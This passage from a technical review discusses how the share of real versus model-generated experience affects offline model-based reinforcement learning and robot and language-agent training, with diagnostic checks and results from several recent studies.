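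A simple test is to halve the uncertainty penalty or conservatism coefficient while keeping f fixed. If the policy's actions change, pessimism was keeping the policy close to the logged data. If they don't, the next step is to check whether the model's predictions respond to the action input, because a model whose predictions don't gives the policy no training signal to change its actions. If they do, a lower f is worth trying.

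Copying the logged behaviour may do little harm when that behaviour is already good. Strong penalties hardly affected NEUBAY's scores on medium-expert data, but significantly reduced them on six of eight low-quality datasets.

### Overfitting to a small dataset

When the log is small, the dynamics model and the critic can both overfit. If the model overfits, its error on held-out transitions rises before f has any effect. If the critic overfits, its error keeps falling on D but rises on held-out transitions.

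Lowering f may help the critic because it reduces how often each real transition is reused. To separate this effect from that of the mix itself, a user with 10,000 logged transitions could compare f = 0.05 after a million updates with f = 0.5 after 100,000. With batches of 256, both runs use each transition 1,280 times on average. If they perform equally well, and a third run of a million updates at f = 0.5 does worse, the problem was reuse, and stopping earlier would fix it. The shorter run may also be undertrained, so it helps to compare the runs at several points during training.

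The closest evidence comes from online training, where the data keeps growing. Barkley and Fridovich-Keil found no significant overfitting in MBPO's dynamics model, and periodically resetting the model did not help. Resetting the policy and critic every 20,000 steps helped on some tasks, and MBPO then beat ordinary SAC on two quadruped tasks. But SAC with the same resets did even better. Heavy reuse had damaged the networks' ability to keep learning, but this explained only part of the failure.

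### How the ratio interacts with other settings

Changing f changes the effect of rollout length and pessimism even if their settings stay the same. In k-step rollouts, one synthetic transition in k ends at the last state, so a fraction (1 − f)/k of the targets in a batch rely on the critic's value at that state.

| Real-data ratio f | k = 1 | k = 5 | k = 100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 95% | 19% | 1% |
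| 0.5 | 50% | 10% | 0.5% |
| 0.8 | 20% | 4% | 0.2% |

The last state of a rollout is not always edge-of-reach, so these shares are upper limits on the problem. Sims and colleagues chose between k = 1 and k = 5, and between f = 0.05 and f = 0.5, for each of 12 datasets. They chose f = 0.5 for all six datasets with one-step rollouts and f = 0.05 for four of the six with five-step rollouts, so they never used one-step rollouts with f = 0.05, the combination with the largest share. The one-step datasets all came from Hopper and Walker2d, so differences between robots could also explain the pattern.

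MOPO penalises only synthetic rewards, so raising f from 0.05 to 0.5 would require a λ 1.9 times as large to keep the average penalty the same on pairs that are equally common in both buffers. But a pair absent from the logged data receives the full penalty at every f, so the larger λ would also make its penalty 1.9 times as large. Because no single λ keeps both penalties constant, a fair comparison of ratios should test more than one value of λ.

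COMBO has a similar problem, because its penalty on unlogged pairs grows with f. For a table-based critic, a user who raises f from 0.5 to 0.8 would have to reduce β from 5 to 2 to keep that penalty the same.

At low ratios, COMBO's bonus for logged pairs that the rollouts never visit can become too large. With β = 0.5 and f = 0.05, the bonus acts like an extra reward of 10. If every later pair also received it, the critic's value would rise by 1,000 at γ = 0.99. The conservatism term itself can therefore push critic values above the possible return, and a run with a lower β would show whether it is the cause.

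### An order of checks

1. Before training a policy, compare predicted and true values on held-out transitions, separately for the reward and each state variable. Fix any large bias in the dynamics model.
2. Train at the current f and compare the critic's values with the highest possible return. If they are too high but the rollout rewards look normal, lower β if the method has one, use several critics or lengthen the rollouts.
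3. Train at f = 0 and f = 1 with the same seeds, dynamics model and number of updates. At f = 1, use a method that controls the value of unlogged actions, such as CQL. Count a run as working if its critic values are possible and its held-out score beats behaviour cloning.
4. Use the table below to decide what to examine next.
5. Test another rollout length and another penalty at the current f.
6. If the problem remains, try other ratios and adjust the penalty or β for each one. The ratio is the right thing to change if a new value beats the current one by more than the noise between seeds, and still does so after these adjustments.

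| f = 0 | Current f | f = 1 | What to examine next |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fails | Fails | Fails | Shared causes, such as the critic's settings or the quality of the log |
| Fails | Fails | Works | The model, rollout length and penalty, before raising f |
| Works | Fails | Fails | Reuse of real data and the critic's handling of unlogged actions, then a lower f |
| Works | Fails | Works | Differences between the buffers, such as reward scaling or rules for ending an episode |
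| Fails | Works | Fails | Nearby ratios, since both sources seem to be needed |
| Works | Works | Works | Whether a better ratio would gain enough to justify a sweep |

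## Mixing real and generated experience for robots and language agents

Most of the policies so far have been small networks that read numerical states such as joint angles. Robots that use cameras and agents that use text need models that predict images, sentences, or compressed versions of them called latent states. Their policies are often large networks already trained on other data. These policies usually learn by imitation, copying the actions in successful trajectories, with no critic. Researchers then describe the mix in whole trajectories, such as 100 real and 100 generated.

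Imitation avoids two of the failures seen in simulated control. There are no critic values to explode, and training does not push the policy towards actions that the model overrates. But the examples themselves can be wrong, and the type of error depends on how researchers make them:

- Wang, Syed and colleagues (2026), in *Interactive World Simulator for Robot Policy Training and Evaluation*, have a person steer a robot inside a video model. The person supplies the actions and the model supplies the images.
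- Qin, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *DexTouch-WM*, take actions recorded on a real robot hand and have a model predict the camera images and touch readings.
- Jiang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Grounded-Dreamer*, generate a video first. A second network, the inverse dynamics model, then infers the robot's actions from the video, so both images and actions can be wrong.
- Li, Wang and colleagues (2025), in a project called Word2World, let a language agent act inside another language model, which predicts the environment's text replies. The same model decides whether the agent has succeeded.

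### From trajectory counts to a sampling probability

If N real and M generated trajectories of equal length go into one pool, a uniform draw gives

f = N / (N + M).

Lei, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *A Mechanistic Analysis of Sim-and-Real Co-Training in Generative Robot Policies*, call this the natural mixing ratio. They had 50 demonstrations from the target setting and about 3,000 from a physics simulator, which gives f = 0.016. One can also set f directly, regardless of the counts. As with single transitions, each real trajectory is then sampled [f/(1 − f)] · M/N times as often as each generated one.

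*RoboDream* (2026) uses a main mixture of 50 real and 100 generated demonstrations. A uniform draw would be one-third real, but the training program samples from each source half the time. The table shows how the gap between the real share of the dataset and the real share of the training samples widens as the generated set grows.

| Real | Generated | f under a uniform draw | Use of each real trajectory relative to each generated one, at f = 0.5 |
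|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 100 | 0.33 | 2 times |
| 50 | 200 | 0.20 | 4 times |
| 50 | 400 | 0.11 | 8 times |

Episode length also affects the mixing ratio, because training often samples single steps or text tokens. If a pool has 100 real episodes of 200 steps each and 100 generated episodes of 50 steps each, half of its episodes are real but 80% of its steps are.

### Changing the share while keeping the total fixed

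Wang and colleagues ran the clearest test of the mixing ratio in robotics. They trained policies on a fixed total of 100 demonstrations per task and varied the mix from all generated to all real. The five tasks included pushing a T-shaped block and threading a rope through clips, and one of the five ran in a physics simulator.

The average scores of two of the policies, Diffusion Policy and ACT, hardly changed with the share of real data. Diffusion Policy averaged 87.9% with only generated data and 90.3% with only real data, while ACT averaged 76.2% and 73.6%, respectively. The score of π0.5, a large pretrained policy, tended to rise with the share of real data, from 73.1% to 88.8%.

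Each physical task had only ten trials per mixture. If the averages cover all five tasks, the difference between two averages has a standard error of up to about 7 points from trial noise alone. The sweep shows that these policies don't collapse without real demonstrations, but it could easily miss a 10-point effect. The rise for π0.5 is slightly more than two standard errors.

Qin and colleagues compared 200 real trajectories (f = 1) with a mix of 100 real and 100 generated ones (f = 0.5). They tested three pretrained policies on four tasks with a robot hand, such as stacking bowls. They also tried two versions of the model, one adapted to the tasks with only robot data and the other with half robot and half human data. The table shows average scores, where 1 means full completion.

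| Policy | 200 real | Half generated, robot-only model | Half generated, robot-and-human model |
|---|---|---|---|
| FTP-1 | 0.731 | 0.688 | 0.694 |
| π0.5 | 0.625 | 0.563 | 0.494 |
| X-VLA | 0.500 | 0.506 | 0.400 |

Across all three policies, the average fell from 0.62 to 0.59 with the first model and 0.53 with the second. The larger drop is only about 1.4 times its standard error, based on ten trials per policy and task. The generated trajectories reused real starting observations and actions, so they contained no new behaviour. Any real loss must therefore come from errors in the predicted images and touch readings. The experiment did not include a run with the 100 real trajectories alone, so it can't show whether adding the generated half helped.

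### Separating the share from the amount in Word2World

Li and colleagues fine-tuned a 7-billion-parameter language model, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, on four sets of successful trajectories: 1,000 real, 1,000 synthetic, 500 of each, and 1,000 of each. The same agent collected the real and synthetic trajectories, so differences in behaviour should not explain the results. The study used two environments, SciWorld (a text game of science experiments) and WebShop (a simulated online shop).

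| Comparison | Real share | Total |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 real, 500 of each, 1,000 synthetic | 1, 0.5, 0 | Fixed at 1,000 |
| 500 of each, 1,000 of each | Fixed at 0.5 | 1,000, 2,000 |
| 1,000 real, 1,000 of each | 1, 0.5 | 1,000, 2,000 |

Only the comparison in the first row tests the ratio. In SciWorld, training on 1,000 synthetic trajectories worked as well as training on 1,000 real ones, and in WebShop synthetic data was about as effective as real data. So the share of synthetic data made little difference when the total was fixed. However, each environment has only 200 test games, which gives a success rate between 50% and 70% a standard error of about 3.4 points, so small effects could have gone undetected.

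Training on 1,000 real and 1,000 synthetic trajectories gave better results in SciWorld than training on either source alone. But the combined set was also twice as large, so the gain could come entirely from the extra data. A run on 2,000 real trajectories would show how much synthetic trajectories help compared with real ones. If the training procedure fixed the number of passes through the data, the larger set also received twice as many updates, so the comparison would also need a control for the number of updates.

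### Adding generated trajectories to a few real ones

A practitioner with 50 demonstrations usually wants to know whether to add generated ones. Adding them increases both the generated share of the data and the total amount. *RoboDream* finds robot motions for similar tasks in DROID, a large public collection of recordings. It renders each motion without its surroundings, and a video model then adds the objects and scene of the target setting. The table shows success rates averaged over four tasks, with 20 trials per task.

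| Training data | Success rate |
|---|---|
| 50 real demonstrations | 36.3% |
| 100 original DROID recordings | 0% |
| 100 generated demonstrations | 15.0% |
| 50 real and 100 original recordings | 45.0% |
| 50 real and 100 generated | 62.5% |

Alone, the generated set did much worse than the real set, but adding it to the real set raised success by 26 points. The generated data probably supplied a wider range of motions, while the real demonstrations showed exactly what the robot would see. As more generated demonstrations were added, average success rose into the low 70s and levelled off at around 200 of them.

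Jiang and colleagues found a similar pattern with fewer real demonstrations. Their "low-data" policies learned from five real trajectories per task, and the mixed set added 50 generated trajectories to a handful of real ones. If that handful is the same five, f is about 0.09 under uniform sampling. The results are averages over seven tasks.

| Training data per task | Diffusion Policy | π0.5 |
|---|---|---|
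| 5 real | 8.6% | 14.3% |
| 50 generated | 42.9% | 55.0% |
| A few real and 50 generated | 52.9% | 65.7% |
| 50 real | 53.6% | 63.6% |

Adding a few real demonstrations raised the success rate by about 10 points, and the mixture did about as well as 50 real demonstrations. But when the researchers changed the backgrounds, tablecloths and lighting in the test, π0.5 succeeded 16.4% of the time after training on 50 real trajectories and 48.6% after training on 50 generated ones. The team had deliberately varied the appearance of the generated scenes, so those scenes covered conditions that the real set lacked. The best share of generated data can therefore depend on how much the test conditions differ from those in the real demonstrations.

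In a separate test on two drawer tasks, success improved with more generated trajectories but levelled off near 150. That test used only generated data, so it can't show how the ratio affects success. The theory predicts a plateau, since more model data can't remove the model's bias. Limited variety could have the same effect, and *RoboDream* suggests both explanations for its plateau.

### When the agent learns by reinforcement

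*DynaWeb* (2026) trains web agents by reinforcement learning on a mixture of real trajectories and rollouts from a model of the web, and varies the proportion of real data. Agents trained only on simulated trajectories tended to do worse than a baseline trained only by imitation. Agents trained with about 40% real data did much better than the baseline, and more real data brought diminishing returns.

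This resembles the pattern on D4RL, where mixed batches generally beat fully synthetic ones. However, *Bridging the Agent-World Gap* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2026) describes the real trajectories in *DynaWeb* as expert trajectories. If so, raising the share of real data would also give the agent more expert behaviour to learn from, which could help even if the model's predictions were perfect.

Training only on generated data worked well for imitation in two projects but poorly for reinforcement learning in *DynaWeb*. The likely reason is that reinforcement learning can exploit errors in the model, a problem imitation avoids. No experiment covered here tests this explanation by training the same agent with both methods on the same mixtures of real and generated data.

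*Generating Critic-Guided Synthetic Experience in Latent World Models* combines the two approaches on three simulated robot tasks with camera input. A policy trained offline proposes 32 actions, and the method shifts each one slightly in the direction that raises the critic's value. It then predicts two steps ahead in the latent model, chooses the best action and stores one predicted transition. The policy learns to imitate the actions in a mixture of logged and generated data.

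| Training | Average success rate |
|---|---|
| Offline data only | 48.2% |
| Plus generated transitions, no critic guidance | 42.2% |
| Plus generated transitions, with critic guidance | 51.6% |

The paper reports the 3.4-point gain as a 7.1% relative improvement. Most of the gain comes from one task, moving a single cube, where success rose from 84.0% to 90.7%. In a separate comparison on that task, the critic's guidance reached 89.3% success without the model's lookahead and 90.9% with it. The 95% interval for the difference runs from −2.1 to 5.6 points, so the critic's guidance may explain nearly all of the improvement.

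The mix in this method also changes automatically during training. The buffer starts with the logged data and gains one generated transition per update, for 500,000 updates. If batches are sampled uniformly from the buffer, f falls from 1 to 0.67 with a log of one million transitions, and to 0.17 with a log of 100,000. The experiments don't vary this schedule, so they can't show whether a constant f would work better.

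### The real data behind the generator

In the D4RL experiments, the policy and the dynamics model learn from the same log. In work on robots and language agents, the model that generates the rollouts has often been trained on far more real data than the policy. *WebWorld* (2026), for example, fine-tuned an 8-billion-parameter language model only on successful trajectories from a synthetic set of 8,000, and reported gains of 9.9% and 10.9% on two web benchmarks. The model that generated those trajectories had learned from 1.06 million real ones.

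| Work | Real data used to train or adapt the generator |
|---|---|
| Wang and colleagues | About 600 episodes of free play for each physical task |
| *RoboDream* | About 40,000 DROID episodes |
| Qin and colleagues | 5 hours of robot data and 100 hours of human data, plus 200 trajectories per task |
| Word2World | 40,000 trajectories for SciWorld and 70,000 for WebShop |
| *WebWorld* | 1.06 million web trajectories |

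A result at f = 0 therefore does not mean that real data is unnecessary. The 600 play episodes took one person about six hours per task. *RoboDream*'s team collected 50 real demonstrations in about two hours, a rate that would yield 150 in six hours. The tasks differ, but the comparison suggests that a task-specific generator saves effort only if it supplies many demonstrations or has other uses, such as testing policies.

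Training the generator on separate data, from other robots or other people's recordings, has a statistical advantage, though. The single-mean formula assumes independent errors, which is more reasonable in this case than when both sources come from one log. Such a generator may therefore add more to a small set of demonstrations than a model trained on those demonstrations could.

### Filtering compared with the ratio

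Jiang and colleagues replay each generated trajectory in a physics simulator and keep it only if the task succeeds there. To test this filter, they trained policies on sets where 100%, 80% or 50% of the trajectories had passed. The table shows their results, averaged over the seven tasks.

| Share that passed the replay check | Diffusion Policy | π0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 42.9% | 55.0% |
| 80% | 32.9% | 42.1% |
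| 50% | 21.4% | 24.3% |

Success roughly halved when half of the trajectories had failed the check. At a fixed dataset size, however, adding bad trajectories also means removing good ones. Training a policy only on the verified half would show how much of the drop comes from the bad examples themselves.

Two other results suggest that quality has a large effect. *RoboDream* added as many generated demonstrations as there were original recordings, and the success rate rose by 17.5 points. In the latent-model experiments, critic guidance raised the success rate by 9.4 points with no change to the training procedure for mixing the data. Both effects are larger than the differences Wang and colleagues saw for Diffusion Policy and ACT across the full range of f, but only the first is larger than the 15.7-point change for π0.5. On this evidence, filtering deserves attention before a fine search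 over ratios. However, none of these studies varies both filtering and ratio in one experiment, which a direct comparison would require.

A filter needs information from a source other than the generator. Word2World uses the model's own predictions to label synthetic trajectories as successful, so the selection can favour the model's mistakes. In WebShop, one weak agent (GPT-4o-mini) succeeded in 4.85% of attempts inside the model but only 0.97% when the researchers replayed its actions in the real environment. The gap was generally much smaller for stronger agents, probably because the model had learned from a stronger agent's trajectories.

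Including real data within a generated rollout can also make the rollout more accurate. When rollouts in WebShop began with real search results, the success of replayed actions rose from 56% of the agent's normal rate to nearly 100%. Counts of real and synthetic trajectories don't reflect this kind of mixing because it occurs within a single trajectory.

A model that evaluates policies more accurately does not necessarily generate better training data. Qin and colleagues also used their models to score the three policies. Scores from the version adapted with human data had an average correlation of 0.84 with real scores, against 0.65 for the robot-only version, but its generated trajectories produced worse policies on average. Each correlation covers only three policies, so the ranking of the two evaluators is uncertain.

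#### Why the ratio sometimes has little effect

Lei and colleagues offer an explanation for flat sweeps. For policies of the diffusion type, which produce an action by gradually removing noise, they show that the weight on real examples is

f · p_real / (f · p_real + (1 − f) · p_other).

Here p_real and p_other measure how common similar observations and actions are in each source. This has the same form as the weight w for a table-based critic, but the network's internal features determine which observations count as similar.

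If the network represents the two sources completely differently, p_other is near zero in the real setting, so the weight stays near 1 for almost any f and the policy learns little from the other source. If the network represents them identically, it mixes their actions even where the correct actions differ. Training works best when the network represents what the sources share in a similar way but keeps enough of the difference to adjust its actions to the real setting.

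In a small artificial problem with about 30 target examples and 3,000 from the other source, the degree of overlap explained around 50% of the variation in error, and the mixing ratio explained about 20%. Lei and colleagues used physics simulators for their robot experiments, so the result may differ for learned generators. A complete lack of overlap can't explain the flat results in Wang and colleagues' sweep, because policies trained with no real demonstrations still worked on the real robot.

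### Whether more real data changes the best share

The single-mean formula predicts that, with a fixed generator, generated data loses value as real demonstrations accumulate. The gains across projects loosely fit this prediction. Adding generated trajectories raised success by 44 to 51 points when there were a few real ones, and by 26 points when there were 50. But the tasks, generators and policies also differed, so these results don't isolate the effect of having more real demonstrations.

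None of these experiments varied the number of real demonstrations and the generated share together. Lei and colleagues tried eight values of f from 0 to 1 on the same sets of demonstrations, but their extra data came from a physics simulator, not a learned model. The closest robot result with a learned generator is *RoboDream*'s scaling test, which probably kept f at 0.5 and changed the variety of generated data.

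The missing experiment need not be very large. Three sizes of real dataset, four values of f and three seeds give 36 policies per task. Testing each policy 20 times would take 720 trials, or 24 hours of robot time if a trial and its reset take two minutes. Every run could draw on the same generated trajectories, and fixing the number of updates would separate the effect of f from that of longer training.
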